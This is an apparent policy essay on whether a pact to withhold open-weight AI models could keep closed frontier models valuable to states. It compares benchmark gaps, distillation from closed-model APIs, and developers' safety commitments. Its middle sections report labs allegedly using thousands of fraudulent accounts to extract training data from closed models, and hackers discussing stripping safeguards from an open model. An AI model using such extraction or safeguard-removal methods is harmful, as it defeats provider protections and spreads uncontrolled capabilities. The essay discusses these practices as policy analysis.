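Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 with 58 points, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* confirms. The best models with published weights at the time were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, tied at 32. On November 5, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro's weights were on Hugging Face. That release alone cut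 the gap between the leader and the best model with published weights from 26 points to 12.

An access bargain that could have survived when the gap was 26 points could have failed once it narrowed to 12. Before November 5, a state that received only Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, would have had a better model than any free one, since Haiku scored 36. After that date, a free model scored ten points higher than Haiku.

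Here is the counting rule on v5, for a pact in force since June:

| Members | Best free model on November 5 | Score | Points behind Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 12 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 12 |
| Moonshot | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 | 32 | 26 |
| Moonshot, Z.ai | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 26 |
| Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek | Best model from anyone else | 26 to 32 | 26 to 32 |

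Like D and E in the hypothetical, DeepSeek and Z.ai can widen the gap only if both join and Moonshot does too. The range in the last row is based on Mistral Large 4's score of 26.0, reported by Raschka (2026) in *aa intelligence index*, and the 32-point ceiling that IT之家 gives for published weights. Once Moonshot joins, the next two signatures together add at most six points.

That ceiling also covers Xiaomi, Tencent, MiniMax, Nvidia and Alibaba. Hedlin lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. But the ceiling covers only models that Artificial Analysis had tested on the new version. On November 2, Raschka found v5 totals for just 15 of the 87 entries in his gallery of model designs that have a page at Artificial Analysis. One of the untested models could score somewhat above 32, but it would have to score about 46 to make Moonshot's signature worthless.

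A pact of Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would have achieved a lag of at most 8.6 months by November 5, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was already public when the pact began. The lag would have been shorter if Xiaomi, Alibaba or another non-member had since published a model better than V4 Pro, and one of them quite likely had.

The best closed models improved too. By November 20, Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken second place on the index, according to Artificial Analysis. The leader's score was therefore at least 58, and K3.1 Pro was still at least 12 points behind. Dborin had predicted that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on December 3, which, given these scores, would have required a large jump in a few weeks.

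### How much of the gap comes from the tests

IT之家 reports that a week earlier, on the previous version of the index, the best open model trailed by only three points rather than 12. That figure counts K3.1 Pro as open, although its weights weren't out yet. The gap widened because Artificial Analysis changed the index. It gave more weight to long practical tasks and replaced most of the public questions with private ones, so 60 per cent of the total score now comes from tests whose questions or answers developers can't see.

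Something similar happened earlier in the year. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 54 each and GPT-5.5 at 60. By June, on a revised index, GPT-5.5 scored 55, K2.6 scored 43 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 42, so the gap had grown from six points to 12 or 13.

One explanation, offered by IT之家, is that open-weight developers tune their models to well-known public tests and lose that advantage when the questions change. But the new tests are also harder, and a harder test can reveal a gap between two models that both did well on an easy one. Closed models may simply be better at long tasks. The index can't distinguish between these explanations, and Raschka warns that a change in score between versions may come from the tests rather than the models.

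Evidence from actual use gives some support to the wider gap. The Agent Arena ranking is based on people's real working sessions with AI agents, including whether they confirm that a task is done, complain or correct the agent. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Developers would find it harder to tune a model to these sessions than to a published list of questions. Fewer than 12 companies may have been ahead, since one company can enter several models.

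The average matters less to a state deciding whether to sign than the tasks it wants a model to do. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, so a state that wanted a model for such work would gain nothing from access to Opus 5.5. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of hard reasoning and knowledge questions, Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent and K3.1 Pro scored 37 per cent.

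Which developer matters most can depend on the task. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to real software projects, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 25.5. If a state cared only about that work, Moonshot's signature would achieve nothing and the pact would have to start with DeepSeek. On DeepSWE, another software test, results reported at K3.1 Pro's release put both companies' models ahead of Opus 5.5, so both would have to withhold their models before access to Opus had any value.

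Closed models had a clearer lead in cyber abilities, which matter most to governments worried about attacks. In the same set of results, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 on the ExploitGym test, against 20.7 for K3.1 Pro and 15.0 for GLM-5.3. That fits AISI's finding that open models can lag closed ones by longer in cyber abilities than in general ones. A bargain focused on cyber defence might therefore work with fewer members than one focused on office work.

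The leader's score also assumes that the state can afford to run the model at full effort. Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task at its highest setting and $0.98 at its lowest, where its score drops 23 points to about 35. K3.1 Pro scores 46 at full effort. A bargain that gave members a small budget for closed-model access could therefore leave them with something worse than the free alternative.

### Which free models a state can run

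Downloading K3.1 Pro is much easier than running it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of which are active at a time. IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in the usual 16-bit format, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. Even the compressed version is too large for an ordinary computer. Holding it in memory would take 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and serving many users would take more.

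For a state that can't assemble such a system, the best free model is the best one that fits on its machines, which changes who has to join. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, a ministry that could run GLM-5.2 but not K3 was 4.9 months behind the frontier whether or not Moonshot joined, so Z.ai's participation would have mattered more.

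Few governments are likely to be in that position for long. A set of 18 processors is a modest purchase for a state, and a hosting company in any country can download the weights and sell access to the model. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own AI systems, so buyers don't have to depend on American chips. Hardware requirements limit people who would misuse a very large model at home more than they limit governments. The count of developers that a pact needs should therefore include those whose models are too large for a personal computer.

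### Newcomers

The list of developers to recruit goes out of date quickly. Between late April and late July 2026, five companies led the open-weight ranking or shared the lead: Moonshot and Xiaomi in April, DeepSeek and MiniMax in June, then Z.ai, then Moonshot again. DeepSeek led partly because of a new index, since its V4 Pro had ranked behind Moonshot's K2.6 on the old one. A list of AI companies drawn up a few years earlier would probably have left out Xiaomi, which is best known for phones.

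The wider field improved just as fast. Artificial Analysis counted two developers with a model scoring above 50 in early June and six by mid-July. DeepSeek's V4 Flash gained ten points from a single update at the end of July. Newcomers can also catch up faster by distilling the models they are trying to match.

Most open-weight releases never come near the top, so not every new developer matters. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, released in November, scored 20. Of the 324 models in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 93 per cent did not advance the open frontier. A pact could ignore nearly all of them, provided its members could tell in advance which developer would release the next model that did.

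June's scores would have been a poor guide to which developers had to join. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was third with 43 points, one behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, and nothing in the ranking suggested that Moonshot mattered more than the other two developers. K3, released less than three months after K2.6, scored 14 points more. A pact between June's two leaders would have had a residual lag of 1.7 months by the end of July.

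The pact therefore needs to include both the developers who are currently within *L\** months of the frontier and those who could get that close before the pact is next revised. At the pace of mid-2026, a developer could cover 14 points in a single quarter. This is a reason to sign up Xiaomi, Alibaba and Mistral now, even though their participation does not yet appear to matter.

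## Can distillation spread a model's abilities even if its weights are withheld?

Anyone who can buy a closed model's answers can train another model on them, so developers that withhold weights may still help an uncommitted developer catch up. Researchers disagree about how many months this saves, but saving three months could be enough to ruin an access bargain.

### Training on another model's answers

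Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then picking one. In the classic form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Suppose the teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2. The student learns from all three numbers, so it also picks up how plausible the teacher finds each wrong answer. If *p_T(x)* is the teacher's probability for token *x* and *p_S(x)* is the student's, training tries to minimise

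−Σ *p_T(x)* log *p_S(x)*

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

An API customer normally sees only the word the teacher picked, Canberra. This rules out the classic method, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The customer can still train a student by minimising −log *p_S(x)* for each token *x* in the teacher's text. One answer teaches the student less than the full probabilities would, but if the teacher samples tokens from its probabilities, the average of this quantity over many answers approaches the sum above. A rival can therefore partly make up for the hidden probabilities by collecting a lot of text.

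A closed developer can't block distillation entirely while it sells access, because customers pay for the model's text. It can hide the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer, as many American developers do. A teacher model can also invent practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's own attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

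### What the student gains

Experiments with public models show large gains on some tasks and small ones on others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning from three commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Llama's score on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths problems, rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. When it was trained on only the questions and answers, it reached 3 per cent. The reasoning helped much less on the harder problems in MATH. Llama scored 12 to 16 per cent there with the reasoning and 11 per cent without it.

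Larger student models retain more of the teacher model's ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 distilled from it on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
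| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA it does little better than the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. Testing it only on ordinary mathematics would greatly overstate its ability.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably lets a developer reach a given level of general ability with several times less computing power, though it calls the evidence weak and doubts that the reduction is as large as tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so on this estimate distillation would narrow the gap but not close it.

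### The accusations against Chinese developers

Much of the public evidence about distillation from closed models comes from the companies that sell them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax mainly targeted Claude's abilities in coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot also targeted data analysis, computer use and vision, while DeepSeek targeted reasoning and grading. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

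Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and other signs, but it hasn't published its logs. Even complete logs would show only what the developers collected, not what they gained by training on it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calls the gains "meaningful" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, though the company can't quantify them precisely.

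OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, warning American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models through distillation (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). On April 23, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that groups based mainly in China were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns.

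On July 22, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios gave no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs in K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether it had enough time to do so. Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before K3 and was unavailable for part of that time. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks distilling Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 but could help later models. Moonshot might still have distilled older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

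The accusations spread to more companies in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to new Anthropic figures reported in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* instead gives the number as seven firms, counting from February.

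China rejects the charges. In April, its embassy in Washington told CNN that it opposed the "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. In late July, Beijing accused American firms of copying Chinese models and threatened trade retaliation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026). In September, Beijing called the American claims unfounded and said that the whole industry uses distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News before it published its article, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to CNN.

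### How much of the progress comes from distillation

None of these accusations measures how much the open models improved from distillation. CNAS says a direct test would require training a Chinese developer's model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. Outside analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

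CNAS relies on indirect evidence instead. It argues that capable companies in a fierce market wouldn't distil on this scale unless it paid off. That is a good reason to think the gain exceeds the cost, but the gain need not be large, because buying answers is cheap compared with buying chips. CNAS also observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on software tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because software skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers chose to concentrate on them. CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can tell which.

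Estimates of how much distillation helps Chinese developers differ widely. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation. CyberScoop reports that American agencies called distillation a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. But Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing it wouldn't hamper the developers much. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to the developers' own published innovations.

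Lambert is sceptical too, although he estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve a model noticeably. For comparison, a set of worked examples for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. He doubts that distillation is crucial to the later stages of these developers' training, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months of lag.

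Much of the disagreement is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes. American developers now spend more than half their computing power on methods of this kind, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. Klein argues that distillation lets a rival acquire the resulting skills without doing all the trial and error itself. Lambert replies that a student model trained on a teacher model's answers still needs extensive reinforcement learning to approach the best models, because it has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the computing power. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a rival may gain less from a new frontier model than one would expect from its scores.

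Both can be partly right. A developer entering a new field, such as research-level physics, may save a lot of time by starting from a closed model's answers, while one that already has a strong model in that field may save very little. Distillation would then shorten the lag most just after closed developers develop a new ability, which is also when access to their models is most valuable to a state.

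Distilled models may also be weaker than their scores suggest. According to the April memo, they can appear to match the originals on selected tests but don't match their full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was once true but isn't always true now, and cites the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. His example doesn't show how much distillation contributes, since a student model that outperforms its teacher must have learned something from another source.

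Ending distillation could lengthen a four-month lag to nearly eight months if Khan is right, but would barely change it if Beren is. Anyone designing an access bargain therefore shouldn't assume that guarding closed models will add several months to the lag, or that a non-member will take as long to catch up as it would on its own.

### From eight months to five

Suppose every capable open-weight developer except one has joined a pact. Working alone, this developer would need eight months to match a new closed model and publish the result. Distillation, or training on the closed model's answers, shortens that to five. As in the earlier example, access is worth 10 units a month to the state, and it must make concessions it values at 60, so it signs only if the lag is more than six months. An eight-month lag makes access worth 80 units, enough for the state to sign. Distillation reduces that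 to 50, so the state stays out even though every member has kept its weights private.

A closed release therefore starts a clock. Distillation can begin only when the uncommitted developer is able to query the model, so the agreement can gain time by delaying that moment. Let *u* be the number of months the developer needs on its own and *d* the number it needs once it can query the model. If it has to wait *h* months after members receive the model, the residual lag is

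*L* = min(*u*, *h* + *d*)

With *u* = 8 and *d* = 5, the wait changes the result as follows:

| Months before the outsider can query the model | Residual lag | Value of access | Worth a cost of 60? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 months | 50 | No |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 | No, it only breaks even |
| 2 | 7 months | 70 | Yes |
| 3 or more | 8 months | 80 | Yes |

A closed developer could create this wait by serving member states first and selling to everyone else two months later. It would lose two months of sales to non-members. Members would also have to guard the model, because if forty governments give their hospitals, universities and companies access, any one of those users could end the wait by passing the model's answers to the outsider.

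One closed developer can't create the wait alone, because its rivals sell similar models. If a second company releases an equally good model half a month later and anyone can query it, *h* is only half a month and the bargain fails. In this example, every closed developer that could match the model within a month would have to guard its API. The September advisory listed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as targets, so a real pact might need all four companies, even though none of them publishes its strongest weights.

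Open-weight models can also serve as teachers. Users can run them without an account and see every probability, which makes the classic method possible. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model. American developers also distil from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling, which was legal, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude forbid such use. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, there would therefore be one fewer free model, and other developers would also lose a teacher. If it kept publishing them, protecting closed models from distillation would achieve less, because developers could distil from Kimi instead.

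### Guarding the API as a duty under the pact

Some of the necessary safeguards already exist. Anthropic looks for signs that a customer is collecting training data in bulk, checks customers' identities more carefully, and shares warnings with other developers and cloud companies. It is also developing ways to make its models' answers less useful for training without degrading them for ordinary customers. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's newer measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of revenue. Anthropic warns that the effect may not last.

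Even a cut of that size may leave enough to be useful. Anthropic counted 180 million messages, an average of 36 million for each of the five firms. A 90 per cent cut would leave each firm with 3.6 million, and a 99 per cent cut with 360,000. According to Lambert, a set of worked examples usually has around a million prompts. A firm could therefore still fill such a set after a 90 per cent cut, but could fill only about a third of it after a 99 per cent cut. This comparison is rough because many messages make poor examples, and those without the model's reasoning are less useful.

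Closed developers also have a reason to free-ride, because a company that turns away suspicious customers may lose their business to a less careful rival. A conditional pledge would at least keep the careful company from being bound alone. The duty to screen customers would also have to cover cloud companies that sell access to the same models.

According to a Fudan University account that cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, but says the Forum does not want to discourage authorised uses.

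Competition law may limit this cooperation. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust penalties when they work together on security. The institute would give this protection only to companies that regularly publish the weights of capable models. That condition could undermine an access bargain like the example above, in which American developers would have to wait until free models of the same quality were no longer a threat to the six-month lead.

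### Independent developers and the charge of theft

Advocates of open models warn that treating distillation as intellectual property theft could also restrict open-weight models in general, including those that companies developed independently, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, already describes Chinese distillation as such theft. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described it more narrowly to the Senate, saying the American companies judged that the Chinese firms had broken their terms of service, which is a breach of contract. A contract claim would target the customer who broke the terms, while a ban on "stolen" models could affect everyone who had downloaded one.

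The accusers also have a commercial interest, since fewer open models would mean less competition for closed ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics say that scrutiny of open models could lead to rules that protect the largest companies. Lambert objects even to the phrase "distillation attacks" because, as bayesiansapien (2026) summarises his argument, it confuses a standard training method with the abuse of an API. Lambert expects the resulting laws to hurt academics and small Western developers while the Chinese companies carry on.

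An access bargain can avoid much of this danger by placing the duty on the companies that sell access. They can refuse a suspicious customer without proving that a finished model is a copy, and independent developers remain free to publish. Researchers who rely on closed models for legitimate work would still need a way to get permission.

Punishing the developer of a distilled model would require proof of the distillation, and researchers have made some progress on finding it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined 13 public series of model versions whose teachers were known. After distillation, the models' responses had moved closer to the true teacher's in all 68 measurements, including 42 on versions that had been trained further since. But these measurements compare each model with its version from before distillation, which an accused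 company may never have published. The method also identifies only the teacher, not how much of the student's ability came from it.

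## What have open-weight developers promised so far?

No leading open-weight developer appears to have promised to withhold the weights of its strongest models. Several have promised not to release a model whose risks they can't control, but each company decides for itself how much risk is too much. Moonshot, which would have lengthened the lag most in 2026 by withholding its weights, did not sign the main international agreement.

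### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary promises. Under the two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless the company reduces them. It also promises to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and check its models against them before deployment. If it can't keep the risks below the thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also agreed to publish its thresholds and procedures in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

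The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20.

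DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi did not sign the commitments. Even if all 20 signatories had withheld the weights of every model they made from the day they signed, a state could still have downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3 at the end of July 2026. Kimi K3 trailed the closed frontier by 1.7 months, so the lag would have been the same as the actual one. If Moonshot had also signed and done the same, the best open-weight model would have come from DeepSeek and trailed by about five months.

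### What the commitments mean for open weights

The Seoul commitments don't forbid companies to publish weights. They ask companies to protect "unreleased model weights", which implies that companies will release others. Two signatories praised openness in the announcement. Najwa Aaraj, the head of TII, said her institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models, and Nick Clegg of Meta pointed to the recent release of Llama 3.

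A company could still find that publishing a model's weights would exceed its own risk threshold. Suppose its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If the company sells access through an API, it can block such requests and ban the people who make them, and it may judge the remaining risk acceptable. If it publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the risk may be above the threshold. The commitments include considering how a model will be deployed, so in that case the company should keep the weights private. But the company chose the threshold and may revise it, provided it explains the change publicly.

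The commitments are also unclear about which models they cover. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "the most advanced models". If that means the most advanced models on the day of release, a company whose model is four months behind the frontier can say that the commitments don't apply to it. That would exempt most of the free models that could undermine an access bargain. If it means the most advanced models of May 2024, the commitments cover every leading open-weight model of 2026.

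The commitments have no minimum-participation condition, so each company's promise applies whether or not its rivals make the same one. This makes sense for a promise about the dangers of a company's own model, because a model that helps an amateur make a virus is dangerous regardless of what DeepSeek has signed. Companies also had little reason to ask for such a condition, since they chose their own thresholds and faced no stated penalty for breaking their word. A pact to protect an access bargain, by contrast, would require a company to give up users to lengthen the lag, and that sacrifice would achieve nothing if a rival published an equally good model.

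### What the signatories did next

Many companies were slow to keep their promises. The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the Seoul commitments, reported after the Paris summit that most of the original 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met them. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models.

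Companies that publish weights had done worse than the rest. The table covers nine of them, with frameworks from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and scores from the Artificial Analysis index of July 2026.

| Company | Signed | Framework by December 2025 | What it says about open release | Open-weight models in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 2024 | Yes | Same risk limits for open and closed models (2026 version) | Muse Glimmer |
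| Nvidia | 2025 | Yes | No condition for halting a release | None above 50 points by mid-July |
| Cohere | 2024 | Yes | No condition for halting a release | None above 50 points by mid-July |
| IBM | 2024 | Only a summary of existing practices | No published framework | None above 50 points by mid-July |
| Mistral | 2024 | No | No published framework | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
| Z.ai | 2024 | No | No published framework | GLM-5.2 (51 points), GLM-5.3 |
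| MiniMax | 2025 | No | No published framework | M3 (44 points) |
| TII | 2024 | No | No published framework | None above 50 points by mid-July |
| 01.AI | 2025 | No | No published framework | None above 50 points by mid-July |

Only three of the nine had published a framework, and only Meta's contained both thresholds for dangerous abilities and a condition for halting a release. Nvidia's has a condition for halting development, and Cohere's is mainly about the security of its business customers. Some of the others may have published frameworks in 2026, and METR cautions that a company may have unpublished documents. That may be true of Mistral, which has promised to show the European Union its framework. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* lists the model's weights as available under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence.

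Z.ai promised in Seoul to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. In June 2026 it released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks, security researchers found the model about as good as leading American models at finding software vulnerabilities, and hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to remove its safeguards. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can tell whether releasing GLM-5.2 broke Z.ai's promise.

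### Meta's rule

Among large open-weight developers, Meta has come closest to promising restraint on open releases, in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its safety framework. Meta first rates a model's risk without safeguards. The rating is "high" if releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group with little training make a known biological weapon. Meta may release a model rated "high" only if tested safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* confirms that the same standards apply to open and closed releases.

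Filters and account bans don't work once users have the weights, so Meta would find it much harder to justify publishing a model it had rated high than selling access to it. But the framework doesn't rule out publishing such a model. Two Meta executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the rating. If Meta publishes the weights of a model it previously kept closed, it must update its public report on that model's risks.

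The new version is stricter in one respect and looser in another. According to METR, the first version based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Meta could therefore have argued that its model didn't meet a threshold because a rival's free model already enabled the same attack. In the new version, the thresholds usually require only that the model would contribute substantially. But Meta also said in the first version that it would stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, and now it may continue if it judges the risks acceptable.

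Developers' most specific promises about weights in 2026 were promises to publish them. In April, Meta released Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. But in August, it published the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to publish those of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Moonshot also gave a date for publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

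### Promises in China, Europe and Washington

DeepSeek and other Chinese companies made their own safety commitments in December 2024. These mirror the Seoul commitments, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that METR cites. DeepSeek has since published the weights of V4 Pro, V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash, so it evidently doesn't think its commitments forbid open release.

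The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter is for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The code is meant to show these developers how to assess and reduce serious risks, as the EU's AI Act requires. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign as of January 2026, though it must still obey the Act.

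METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows how a company might follow the code. It requires the company to protect a model's unreleased weights unless the model is worse than an open-weight model already on the market, since thieves could simply download the better one. Each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, more companies can therefore relax their security.

President Trump and six companies signed an accord in Washington on September 29, 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes legally unenforceable promises on internal controls and outside auditors. The reported terms don't limit the publication of weights. An auditor could check whether Meta follows its own framework, but no Chinese developer signed the accord.

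### The letter of July 2026

Over the summer, every company that signed the accord except Anthropic had argued against restrictions on open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered acting against open models after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, possibly by sanctioning Chinese developers accused of distillation. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter on July 24 urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Its original signatories, listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), include Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face.

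The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the letter, and that these three would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined. The later list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200 names, including Amazon, Cohere and SpaceX. If SpaceX's signature counts for xAI, half of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments also signed the letter.

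Signing the letter didn't oblige a company to publish anything, and OpenAI and Google still withhold the weights of their strongest models. The letter opposes government restrictions, so a company could sign it and still join a voluntary pact to withhold weights. However, the letter's reasons for openness also count against such a pact.

### The case for publishing

Open weights let a start-up, school or hospital use an advanced model without training one or paying a closed developer for every task. According to the letter, they also create competition among cloud companies, chip makers and application developers, as well as model developers. An access bargain deliberately gives up some of this benefit, because access to a closed model is worth more when the free alternative is worse. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the best free model would have scored 32 points instead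 of 46. States that signed the bargain would have been compensated with access to a closed model, but a small company in a country that hadn't signed would just have had a worse free model.

Open weights also give users control. An organisation that has the weights on its own machines can keep its data private and adapt the model, and no supplier can cut it off. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, gives a recent example of the risk of being cut off. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both models were offline worldwide for 18 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the second day. According to Axios, the shutdown followed a dispute between Anthropic and the White House over how serious a security flaw was. Foreign customers had no part in the dispute.

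This is a serious problem for an access bargain. A state could accept inspections, obey every limit and still lose access to its model because of an argument in Washington. It would want a guarantee of supply, or a copy of the model run by a licensed body on its own territory. Without either, it might prefer a free model several months older.

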